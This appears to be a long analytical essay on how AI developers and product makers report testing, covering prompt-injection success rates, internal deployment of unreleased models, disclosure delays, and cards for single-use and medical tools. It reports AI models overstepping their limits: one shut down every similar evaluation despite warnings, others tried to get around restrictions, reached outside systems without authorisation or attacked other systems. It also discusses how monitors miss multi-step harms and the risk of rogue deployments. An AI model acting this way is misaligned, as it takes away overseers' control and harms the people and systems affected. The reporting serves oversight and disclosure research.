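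There is a good case for leaving most of the testing to model developers, because they have the staff and access to attack a model properly. Nearly all of the 30 agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so one thorough injection test can inform many products. A small company that tried to repeat the test would probably do it badly.

But a model developer's best result may depend on safeguards that other companies don't have. Browser attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 55.41% of the time without safeguards and 4.05% with them, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*. A company that built its own browser agent on Sonnet 4.6 without equivalent protection could be much closer to the higher figure, and only that company could measure its agent's actual rate. Nine of the 30 agents let customers choose between models from different providers, so no single model's card would describe them.

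TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reaches a similar conclusion about OpenAI's models. GPT-5.6 resisted direct injections, which come from the user, better than before. Security against indirect injections, which come from material the model reads, still depended on the permissions and controls around the model. TechRepublic recommends that application code check every tool call against the user's permissions, and that a person approve payments, data exports and destructive operations. Product builders have to implement most of these measures, so they are also the ones who can report whether the measures work.

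It makes sense for each company to report on what it controls. The model developer could publish attack success rates by surface and number of attempts, with and without safeguards, and say which safeguards other companies get when they use the model. The company that builds the agent could list what the agent may do without asking, then publish test results for missed confirmations, needless interruptions and accidental deletions under the default settings. It would need to repeat those tests when it changed the model.

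Some builders would object to the cost, and others might fear helping attackers. OpenAI withheld details of its red teaming because of that risk but still published success rates, and other companies could do the same. The cost is a more serious problem for a small company, though a deletion test needs little more than some folders and an afternoon of work.

Customers would have to run their own tests of any changes they make. HubSpot's agents ask for approval by default, but a customer can set one to run in the background without approval. If that agent writes to clients, neither OpenAI nor HubSpot can say how often it will send a message the customer would have stopped.

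## What is reported about internal use and restricted releases?

The companies that train AI models are usually the first to use them. Engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI use unreleased models to write code, run experiments and generate training data, and the models often have access to company systems that no customer's agent could reach. This use can begin weeks before a public release, so outsiders who rely on a system card published on release day learn about it only after the period of internal-only use is over. Companies may not publish a card for a model they only use internally.

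### Six weeks of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and published the system card six weeks later, on 7 April. Staff could use earlier models as soon as a version had done well enough in the tests that accompany training. Because Anthropic was worried about this model's abilities, it kept the model out of tools such as Claude Code for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick checks. In one check, the model worked under monitoring through a week's worth of real coding requests from staff. The team found no sign that the model was pursuing goals of its own, and Anthropic opened it to staff.

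The review missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only once staff were using the model in their everyday work. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to end a single evaluation that had stopped producing useful results. The model shut down every similar evaluation at the company, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic admits it didn't know how risky the early versions were when it first deployed them.

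A longer review might have missed much of this too. Anthropic says its automated tests don't imitate very long sessions well, and a small group of testers can't reproduce the variety of work across a company. Rare behaviour is also hard to find in a small sample. Anthropic's monitoring caught the model trying to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. If the rate were exactly 0.01%, a test of 1,000 responses would have about a 90% chance of containing no such attempt, while a million responses in ordinary use would contain about 100. Some of the most useful evidence about a model therefore appears only after staff have used it for a while.

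### What developers could disclose

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), a paper presented at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML, proposes what companies should report about the models they use themselves. It covers any model a company uses for "privileged" tasks, which shape its research or infrastructure, such as generating training data or maintaining core systems. Other researchers count only models that nobody outside the company can use. By that narrower definition, Mythos Preview would have stopped counting as soon as Anthropic gave it to outside partners, even though Anthropic's staff were still using it for the same work.

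| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on benchmarks relevant to AI research; differences from released models; share of computing that goes to running internal models | Outsiders can judge the pace of progress and the likely dangers | Reveals strategy and may push competitors to speed up |
| Usage | Kinds of task; how long the model works without human steering; share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews | Outsiders can judge how bad an accident might be | Reveals working methods and may attract criticism |
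| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and other controls; attempts to defeat them; results of misalignment tests | Outside experts can find weaknesses | Helps attackers, or a misaligned model, evade the controls |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; planned responses to bad behaviour | Outsiders can judge whether the company manages the risk responsibly | May embarrass the company, or discourage it from looking for problems |

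Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by publishing summaries and giving the details in confidence to regulators or independent testers. For example, a company can safely describe how it trains a model to behave well, but a detailed account of its monitoring might help someone evade it. They concede that a regulator could still find a company's practices inadequate, but allowing regulators to identify such problems is one of the reasons for giving them the details.

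They also pick four disclosures to start with, which they think offer the most benefit for the least trouble. These are the behaviours a company watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones, what safeguards it has, and the proportion of changes to its training process that a human expert reviews.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed

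Anthropic's documents on Mythos Preview cover much of this list. The card compares the model with Claude Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software, Mythos Preview scored 0.83 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.67. Anthropic says in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day as the card, that staff use the model in research, model training, security and work on safeguards, sometimes with little human involvement. The model can't manage access controls, but it could attempt most of the other harmful actions that Anthropic considered.

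Anthropic also says it found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It thinks they matter little for this model, but says the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones. Anthropic redacted some passages for commercial reasons or to prevent misuse, and promised to show them to some outside reviewers.

OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that some OpenAI staff had been using a model designed to work on a problem for very long periods. OpenAI paused their access after the model misbehaved in ways that existing tests hadn't captured. Many of OpenAI's controls judged one action at a time, but a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result that nobody would have approved. OpenAI therefore added a monitor that examines the session as a whole and can pause it. It also wrote new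 tests based on the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer.

To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI gives no counts, so readers can't tell whether the safeguards caught six in ten of these actions or 99 in 100. The severity ratings are debatable, since one of the low-severity cases was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on its machine if it hadn't timed out.

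The post is candid about what went wrong and explains the monitoring well, but it leaves most questions about usage open. OpenAI doesn't name the model, publish its benchmark scores, or say how many people used it or how much of its work a human reviewed. The main evidence of the model's ability is that it disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim in geometry. That result is impressive, but it doesn't help anyone estimate how the model would behave on a routine coding job.

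### How long outsiders wait

A company can report on internal use in each system card or in a separate report on a regular schedule. Charnock and colleagues prefer the regular report because a card may leave out work that didn't contribute to the model being released. They suggest publishing every 90 days or whenever internal use changes significantly, whichever comes first. California already requires quarterly summaries of internal use, but those are confidential.

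Anthropic's Risk Reports are the nearest public equivalent, since each one covers several models and appears independently of any release. Anthropic wrote a pilot version in 2025 and followed it with its *Risk Report* (2026) in February. The next came out on 14 August and covered the period up to 15 July. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the August report disclosed an internal model, Model 2, which staff were using "heavily" for coding, agentic work and data generation. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory models it routinely trains without intending to release them. The public might never have heard of Model 2 if Anthropic reported only on the models it released.

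The August report also revealed problems that had little to do with any particular model. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) lists among them an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats, though they did run on customers' chats. Someone who read about these filters in a system card would have understood the public product accurately but had no reason to suspect that contractors were using the models without them.

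| What happened | When | When the company disclosed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 42 days |
| Contractors used Claude without biological-weapons filters | May 2025 to April 2026 | 14 August 2026 | About 15 months from the start, 4 from the end |
| Anthropic's staff used Model 2 | By 15 July 2026 | 14 August 2026 | At least 30 days |
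| OpenAI paused its long-running model | No date given | 20 July 2026 | At least several weeks |
| Claude models reached outside systems during tests | From April 2026 | 30 July 2026 | More than three months for the earliest case |

Even with regular reporting, events can go undisclosed for months. If a company reports every T days and publishes each report L days after its cut-off date, an event at a random time will stay undisclosed for T/2 + L days on average and T + L days at most. Anthropic's two Risk Reports of 2026 came about 180 days apart, and the August one appeared 30 days after its cut-off date. At that interval and lag, the average wait is about 120 days and the maximum about 210. Reporting every 90 days with the same lag would cut the average to 75.

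Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which applied when staff began using Mythos Preview, gave the company 30 days to publish a discussion of any internal model that posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. The 30 days began only when Anthropic determined that a model fitted this description, and the policy set no deadline for deciding, so a 42-day gap did not necessarily break the rule. The blog post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* says Anthropic could have complied by making that decision after 8 March, or by deciding that the extra risk wasn't significant. The post calls this case unclear but says Anthropic probably broke a related rule on public deployment, because some partners had been using the model for several weeks before 7 April. Anthropic has since replaced Version 3.0, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026)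 took effect on 8 July.

### Tests and training need reports too

In 2026, AI agents accessed outside systems without authorisation while companies were testing or training them. Testing and training are therefore deployment contexts too, with their own tools, safeguards and possible victims. Reports on them should describe these conditions as well as the scores.

Safeguards in internal use and restricted releases can differ sharply from those in a product. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that, to evaluate the models involved in its incidents, it deliberately ran them without cyber safeguards. There are good reasons to test a model that way, but results from the safeguarded product don't show how safe the test itself is.

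Timing also limits what a card can disclose. According to a letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress, Anthropic's earliest incident went undetected for roughly three months, and the company began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The cards Anthropic published in May and June couldn't have mentioned an incident the company hadn't yet found, so only a later report or a correction could have informed their readers.

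A day before that disclosure, OpenAI wrote in its post on long-running models that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring staff access to the model. This statement was about internal use, but a reader could easily have taken it as reassurance about OpenAI's testing too.

### Checking what companies report

Outsiders can't use an internal model, so they have few ways to test what a company reports about it. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because public statements create a record that regulators can later use against them. That deterrent seems limited, since a false statement doesn't hurt a company until someone discovers that it is false.

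More of the evidence in these reports now comes from internal use. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, found that Anthropic's February judgement about its model's ability to automate research rested primarily on a survey of 16 staff, because most of the formal tests had become too easy for the model. In April, Anthropic again gave staff experience as the main reason for thinking that Mythos Preview could not replace its researchers. Such impressions are useful but can be wrong. In the first weeks, staff claimed several times that the model had independently produced a major research contribution, but when Anthropic investigated, each contribution turned out to be smaller than claimed or different.

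The best outside check of internal use so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against efforts to stop it.

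The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could redact non-public information and leave the project silently, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and withdrew. METR also says it sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies influenced its decisions. The report is therefore stronger evidence for the risks it describes than for the absence of others.

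METR's approach can also find faults that a written disclosure would miss. Charnock and colleagues mention that one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic could have described the system accurately in a report without knowing about any of them.

### Which version produced the result?

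Companies release some models only to selected users. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. It monitored their use for misuse but didn't block suspicious requests, because defenders have legitimate reasons to make many such requests. The model's system card, which is more than 240 pages long, was the first Anthropic had published for a model it didn't make generally available.

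The results in it come from several versions of the model:

| Result in the Mythos Preview card | Version tested |
|---|---|
| Most benchmarks and safety tests | Final version, with safeguards |
| Automated tests on chemical and biological weapons | Several versions, including one without safeguards; Anthropic reports the highest score |
| Expert red teaming and uplift trials in biology | An earlier version without safeguards |
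| Outside tests of cyberattacks on simulated networks | An early version |
| Comparison with other companies' models on alignment | An earlier version |
| The most severe incidents in internal use | Earlier versions |

Anthropic's partners received the final version of the model. It may be more capable at cyber tasks than the outside tests showed, partly because performance in those tests was still improving when the testers reached their limit on the model's output. The final version would probably misbehave less often than the internal incidents suggest, because Anthropic changed the training in response to them. The company still urged partners not to use the model where a reckless action could cause hard-to-reverse harm.

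Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which followed in June, share one card and one set of weights. In subjects such as mathematics, which rarely trigger Fable 5's extra safeguards, a single score can probably describe both. In cybersecurity they need separate scores, because Fable 5 passes cyber requests to Opus 4.8. A bank that uses Fable 5 to look for flaws in its own software would want to know the score with the safeguards on and what share of its legitimate requests would go to Opus 4.8. Someone estimating what an attacker could do after defeating those safeguards would need the Mythos 5 score.

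Comparing overall risk ratings requires the same care with versions and dates. Sixteen days after publishing the June card, Anthropic corrected its summary to describe alignment risk as "very low" instead of "low", matching the body of the document. In August it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web. Someone who compared the August rating with an uncorrected copy of the June card would have seen no change, even though Anthropic's risk rating had risen.

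OpenAI restricts access to GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities, so readers need to know which level of access was tested when it scored 100% on ExploitBench. A company with ordinary access needs to know how well Astra finds and fixes flaws with the restrictions in place. A security team with full access needs the unrestricted score. It also needs evidence that Astra stays within its assignment, because AISI found that the model sometimes attacked other systems in simulated exercises.

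## How do documents written for a single use report testing?

Cloud companies, suppliers of hospital software and government departments publish documents about products built for a single use. These documents are often good at explaining where a product is likely to fail, but it is harder to learn from them how often it will. One would expect the makers of single-purpose products to report more useful tests than the developers of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, who can't test their models on every job their customers have in mind. A company that sells software for reading passports, for example, can test it on passports.

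### Amazon's AI Service Cards

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, publishes AI Service Cards for individual products. One of these, *Amazon Textract AnalyzeID*, covers a service that extracts names, addresses and other details from identity documents. The card, about six pages long, begins with the service's intended uses and limitations, then explains how AWS designed it and gives advice on deploying it.

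AWS illustrates the limits with two customers. A security guard uses a document scanner to check a visitor's driving licence against the expected visitor's name and address. A recruiter collects an applicant's details from a licence held up to a webcam during a video interview. The scanner produces sharp, well-lit images, but the webcam images may be blurred, and glare or a thumb may hide some of the text. AWS warns that the two customers will probably see different error rates even if both set up the service perfectly.

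The recruiter still needs to know how large the difference is. AWS tests the service on several datasets because it thinks no single dataset fully shows how the service performs. In a blog post about the cards, AWS says it publishes example results on a dataset that represents a common use. It calls these results a starting point and encourages customers to test the service on their own material. If the published dataset consisted of clean scans, the error rate would be about right for the guard but too low for the recruiter.

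For Transcribe, its speech recognition service, AWS uses recordings of speakers who represent the people likely to use it. Each recording comes with a correct transcript and the speaker's demographic attributes, so AWS can compare results between groups. One of its measures is the word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of words the software replaced, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words the person said.

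The card for AWS HealthScribe, which transcribes medical conversations and drafts notes from them, has an example. A speaker says "The patient has high blood pressure" and the software writes "The patent has a hyper tension". AWS treats "hyper" as a substitution for "high", "a" as an insertion and the missing "blood" as a deletion. With two more substitutions, "patent" and "tension", that makes five errors in six words, or 83%. (Scoring programs usually look for the match with the fewest errors, which here is four substitutions, or 67%.)

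A doctor would probably understand the garbled sentence anyway. If the software had written "low" instead of "high", the word error rate would be only 17%, but the mistake could lead to the wrong treatment. So the metric may be unsuitable even when the test data fit the use. A hospital would learn more from separate error rates for drug names, doses and words such as "no" and "not".

Some of the most useful entries concern what a product can't do. AWS says its tool for detecting toxic speech works only on recorded files in US English and doesn't cover stereotypes or child sexual abuse material. AWS suggests using the tool to moderate voice chat. Because it needs a recording, a games company could use it to review a session afterwards, but not to cut off an abusive player during the game.

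AWS notes that Transcribe can use the whole recording when it processes a voicemail, but must return partial results as the audio arrives when it transcribes live speech. A test score from recordings may therefore overstate how well the service would caption a live lecture.

### Microsoft's Transparency Notes

Microsoft publishes Transparency Notes for its AI services, including one for Face, which finds and compares faces in pictures. Microsoft counts the people who use a system, the people it affects and the environment around it as parts of the system. This is broader than the usual system card, which covers the product but seldom the people it affects.

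Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Vision Face API* backs up the company's guidance on uses by limiting the service to customers who have registered and received approval. Microsoft can therefore refuse access, whereas an ordinary model card relies on readers to follow its warnings voluntarily. Customers must also arrange meaningful human oversight, set strong technical limits that make misuse less likely, provide a way for people to give feedback, add any protections their own scenario requires and follow Microsoft's acceptable use policy.

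The note can't give an error rate for every customer, because lighting, camera angle and image quality all affect face recognition. In its integration guidance, Microsoft tells customers to test thoroughly "with real life conditions and data". This advice is reasonable, since Microsoft doesn't know each customer's conditions, but it is hard to follow when errors are rare. To show with 95% confidence that the system mistakes one person for another less than once in 10,000 comparisons, a company would need about 30,000 comparisons without a mistake. Comparing every possible pair of employees at a 50-person firm would provide only 1,225.

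Even a product that only compares faces has more than one use, and a customer who reads a single error rate for "face matching" could badly underestimate the risk of false matches in some of them. At an error rate of one in 10,000 comparisons, a visitor compared with a single passport photo has a 0.01% chance of a false match. If a shop compares the same visitor with 10,000 photos of suspected thieves, the chance of at least one false match is about 63%, assuming the comparisons are independent.

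### Labels for medical prediction tools

For nearly two years, US law required something like a model card for the prediction tools that hospitals' electronic health record software often includes. One tool might estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and another the risk that a patient will soon be readmitted. Each tool does one job, unlike the general chat assistants that people also ask about their health.

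The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), certifies health record software. HHS (2023) announced new transparency requirements for prediction tools and said that certified software supported the care provided by more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians. Certification is voluntary, but doctors and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes and avoid lower payments.

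From January 2025, developers of certified software had to give users access to 31 "source attributes" for each prediction tool they supplied. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a post on a personal blog about AI in medicine, summarises them. They included:

- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use, and the patients it was meant for
- its known risks and limits
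- the data it learned from
- how the developer validated it, and how well it performed
- how the developer would maintain and monitor it

This disclosure resembles the model card that researchers proposed in 2018, and it lists the intended patients alongside the evidence from testing. The developer also had to manage the tool's risks and review the information every year. But the rule set no minimum accuracy, so an inaccurate tool could comply if its developer described it honestly.

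### The end of the federal requirement

In December 2025, ONC proposed to remove all of this. The wider rule received more than 6,400 comments, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep its decision support requirements unchanged. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed removing the label.

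National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* explains that ONC's final rule, HTI-5, published on 28 October 2026, goes ahead with removing the source attributes, users' access to them and the duty to manage a tool's risks. These changes take effect on 28 December 2026. But ONC dropped only 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, instead of the 34 it had proposed. For tools that apply established medical guidelines, it kept a requirement that lets users give feedback.

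Developers used to test whether certain features were safe for people to use and report the results. Now they only have to attest that they meet the standard for safe design.

ONC argued in its proposal that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the labels. It said there was no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened one. It also objected that the requirement slowed innovation and did not apply to other technology companies in healthcare. In the final rule, ONC added that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and for federal rules against discrimination. HHS expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, though the labels account for only part of that.

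The California Department of Justice (2026) disputed the claim about readers. In 2022 it began asking hospitals how they used commercial decision-making tools. Many said they relied on vendors' assurances that the tools were ethical and unbiased, and that they knew little about how vendors built their models. The department also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. The survey is weaker evidence than it appears, because people can value a label without reading it.

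ONC is probably right about the doctor on a night shift, but that doctor doesn't choose the software. Nonalgorithmic argues that the label's main readers were the hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams, who could ask for it before approving a tool and later compare the vendor's claims with the tool's performance. One careful reader on a purchasing committee can protect thousands of patients, so the number of clinicians who opened a label is a poor measure of its value. FDA device review doesn't fully replace the label, because it doesn't cover many of these tools.

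Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises them to review their agreements, because much of what certification used to guarantee will now depend on contracts and the market. A large hospital group can probably insist on all 31 items, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power, and ONC assumes that developers will invest their savings in new technology instead of cutting prices. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) says that ONC may return to AI oversight in a later rule, HTI-6. It isn't clear that this would bring back any transparency requirements.

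### The Coalition for Health AI's model card

CHAI offers a voluntary alternative, the Applied Model Card. On this template, the developer lists the intended users and patients, the settings in which people should not use the tool, known risks and biases, the source of funding and plans for maintenance. Test results go under three headings: usefulness, fairness and safety. For each metric, the developer gives the result, explains how to interpret it and describes the data and the validation.

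A hospital needs the explanation to understand what a score would mean on the ward. For example, a card could report 90% accuracy for a sepsis tool that never raised an alarm, if 10% of the hospital's patients had sepsis.

The California Department of Justice says that CHAI has introduced the cards in 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente. The cards are voluntary and cover far fewer hospitals than federal certification did. Their results come from developers unless someone else has repeated the test.

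### When a hospital checked the developer's figures

Epic, a large supplier of health record software, sold hospitals a tool that scored patients' risk of sepsis. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan repeated a test of the tool by comparing its scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019.

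Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. At Michigan the AUC was 0.63. The table shows the results when the researchers counted every score of 6 or more as an alert.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
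|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The tool missed 67% of the sepsis cases (1,709 of 2,552). Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis (843 of 6,971), so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case. Doctors had already noticed many of those cases. In just 183 stays, the tool identified a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. These were the stays where an alert could have helped most.

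Epic objected that the study didn't allow for the tuning hospitals do before using the tool. Michigan is also only one health system, and others might have done better. But a buyer who saw only the developer's AUC would have had no warning that performance could fall this far, and a complete federal label could have listed that same AUC. Labels are therefore most useful to a hospital that also checks the tool on its own patients.

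In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and now recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. This should make the model fit each hospital better, but Epic can no longer publish a single accuracy figure for a model that differs between hospitals.

A prediction can also be accurate but wrong for its use. The California Department of Justice describes an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to find patients who needed extra care. The algorithm used the cost of patients' care to measure how ill they were. Black patients often had less access to care, so less was spent on them and the algorithm underestimated their needs. Testing how well it predicted costs would not have exposed the problem. The label would have had to state plainly that the algorithm predicted spending, and someone at the hospital would have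 had to ask whether spending was the same as need.

### Public records of government algorithms

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is meant for people affected by an algorithm as well as for specialists. The government introduced it in 2021 and made it mandatory for central government departments in 2024. It applies to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact directly with the public.

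Each record begins with a short explanation in plain language. A longer part then covers who is responsible for the tool, why the department chose it and what alternatives it considered. The department also describes how and how often staff use the output, what training they have and how somebody can appeal against a decision. Technical entries on the model, its data and its performance come next, followed by the risks.

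The entries about staff and appeals in an ATRS record let a department describe how a person reviews a model's output, and a claimant can hold the department to that description. Most model cards can't show whether such a review takes place.

The standard is looser about testing. Departments describe performance in their own words and don't have to use a common metric or reach a minimum score. One department could complete the entry by reporting error rates for different groups of applicants. Another could complete it by writing only that the supplier had tested the tool, which would give a claimant nothing to check.

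Departments have also been slow to publish records. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that only 33 had appeared by January 2025. The collection has grown since then, but a department without a record may still have an algorithm to declare.

Without such records, the public may have to go to court for basic facts. The US Medicare programme is running a pilot called WISeR, in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records about it through a lawsuit and released a second set in October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic, the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). A good public record would give both approval rates, because a patient could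 learn little about her chances from the software's rate unless she also knew that a clinician would review the cases it didn't approve.

### When a general model does the narrow job

When a system has a fixed use, its developer can more easily choose test data and state limits that a buyer can understand. AWS, for example, can warn a recruiter about glare. But a fixed use doesn't oblige the developer to publish numerical test results, and some developers could give sensible advice about oversight and lighting without including any.

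The advantage also shrinks when a narrow product runs on a general-purpose model. For example, the document for a hospital's discharge-letter assistant could accurately report the model's excellent scores in mathematics and coding, but the hospital would still not know how often the assistant leaves out a patient's allergy.

AWS's *Amazon Titan Text Premier*, a card for a general language model, defines the model's effectiveness for a particular use as the percentage of test prompts from that use on which it gives an effective result. The card tells customers to choose the prompts and measure this themselves, because they know best which ones represent their work. It adds that safety depends on both the model and the test set.

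Makers of narrow products can apply that principle directly. For example, the company behind the discharge-letter assistant could collect a few hundred real cases, with patients' permission, and have doctors compare each draft with the notes. It could then publish the rates of omitted allergies, wrong doses and invented diagnoses, along with the version of the underlying model. This would give customers error rates for discharge letters, which they currently lack.

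## Do the reported results describe behaviour in actual use?

Test results in system cards are usually better at showing which of two models fails more often than at showing how often either will fail in use. The maker of a discharge-letter assistant can test it on real letters, but the developer of a general-purpose model has to estimate what millions of people will ask for and under what conditions. OpenAI now tries to estimate this by using a new model to replay past conversations, and has compared some of the resulting forecasts with what happened after release.

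### From a test score to a failure rate

A test can differ from ordinary use in the mix of requests, the standing instructions, the tools, the safeguards and the length of the conversation. The developer may also update the model after the test, and the model may behave differently during the test because it recognises it as one.

The mix of requests can change the result even if everything else stays the same:

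failure rate in use = sum over all kinds of request of (share of use × failure rate)

A hypothetical system fails 1% of chat tests and 3% of agent tests. If half the tests are of each kind, its average failure rate in testing is 2%. If 90% of real requests are chat and 10% are agent tasks, its failure rate in use is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 3%, or 1.2%. For a customer who uses the system only as an agent, the rate is 3%.

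A test average can also improve while the product fails more often in use. Suppose an update cuts the agent failure rate to 1.5% but raises the chat failure rate to 1.2%. The test average falls from 2% to 1.35%, but the failure rate in use rises from 1.2% to 1.23%.

Failure rates on difficult test prompts can be far higher than those in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives two results for harassment. On prompts selected for their difficulty, the model's replies broke the rules 17.8% of the time. On prompts that resembled ordinary ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI estimated a rate of 0.056%, about 320 times lower. A reader who took 17.8% for the everyday rate would greatly overestimate how often the model breaks these rules.

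Results also depend on the agent's instructions. OpenAI tested agents in simulated workplaces with and without a policy on when to ask for approval. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, but GPT-6 Astra's only from 6.8% to 4.3%. Users get the policy by default, so the figures with the policy are closer to what they would see. A company that wrote a looser policy for its own agent would need to test the agent again.

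The length of a task can also affect the result, because a model that follows an instruction for ten minutes may lose track of it after ten hours. After problems with a long-running model, OpenAI concluded that tests should match the range and length of real tasks.

Even a well-matched test can go out of date. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum for an update to GPT-6 Luna dated 29 October 2026, 37 days after OpenAI added that model to the Astra card.

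### What a test with no failures can show

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model passes all of 1,000 independent trials. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 0.3%. The result is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a failure rate as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, the model would fail about 30,000 times in ten million requests.

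If a large test finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. To show that a failure happens less than once in ten million requests, a developer would need about 30 million trials without one. Whether that is worth attempting depends on the harm, since 30,000 deleted folders are a more serious problem than 30,000 clumsy refusals.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 1,000 prompts are slight variations on 50 scenarios, and the model responds the same way to every variation of a scenario, the developer effectively has only 50 trials and the upper limit is about 6%.

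Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs after Apollo's prompt had explained the harm. Even that result is consistent with a failure rate of 0.015%, or 1,500 failures in ten million similar tasks.

### Replaying past conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI forecasts a new model's bad behaviour before release. The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, without identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model writes the next reply, and another model grades it for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as producing sexual content or lying about the use of tools. The share of replies that show each kind is the forecast of how often it will occur after release.

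After release, the researchers apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates. They also run an automated search for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the list. The method's great advantage is that nobody has to guess what people will ask.

OpenAI estimated a harassment rate of 0.056% for GPT-5.5, or 56 in every 100,000 replies, by replaying conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking. The estimate does not account for OpenAI's other safeguards, so the company expected a lower rate in the product. OpenAI called the method experimental and warned that some estimates had significant biases.

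OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts 8.6 harassing replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 85% below the rate in the previous card. Most of this drop probably comes from a change in OpenAI's method between the two cards. When OpenAI also ran GPT-5.5 through the new replay, it found no significant difference in harassment between the two models.

The same comparison showed two statistically significant changes in prohibited content. Sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad replies about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories. With ten categories, about one such change would appear by chance, so neither result is very secure.

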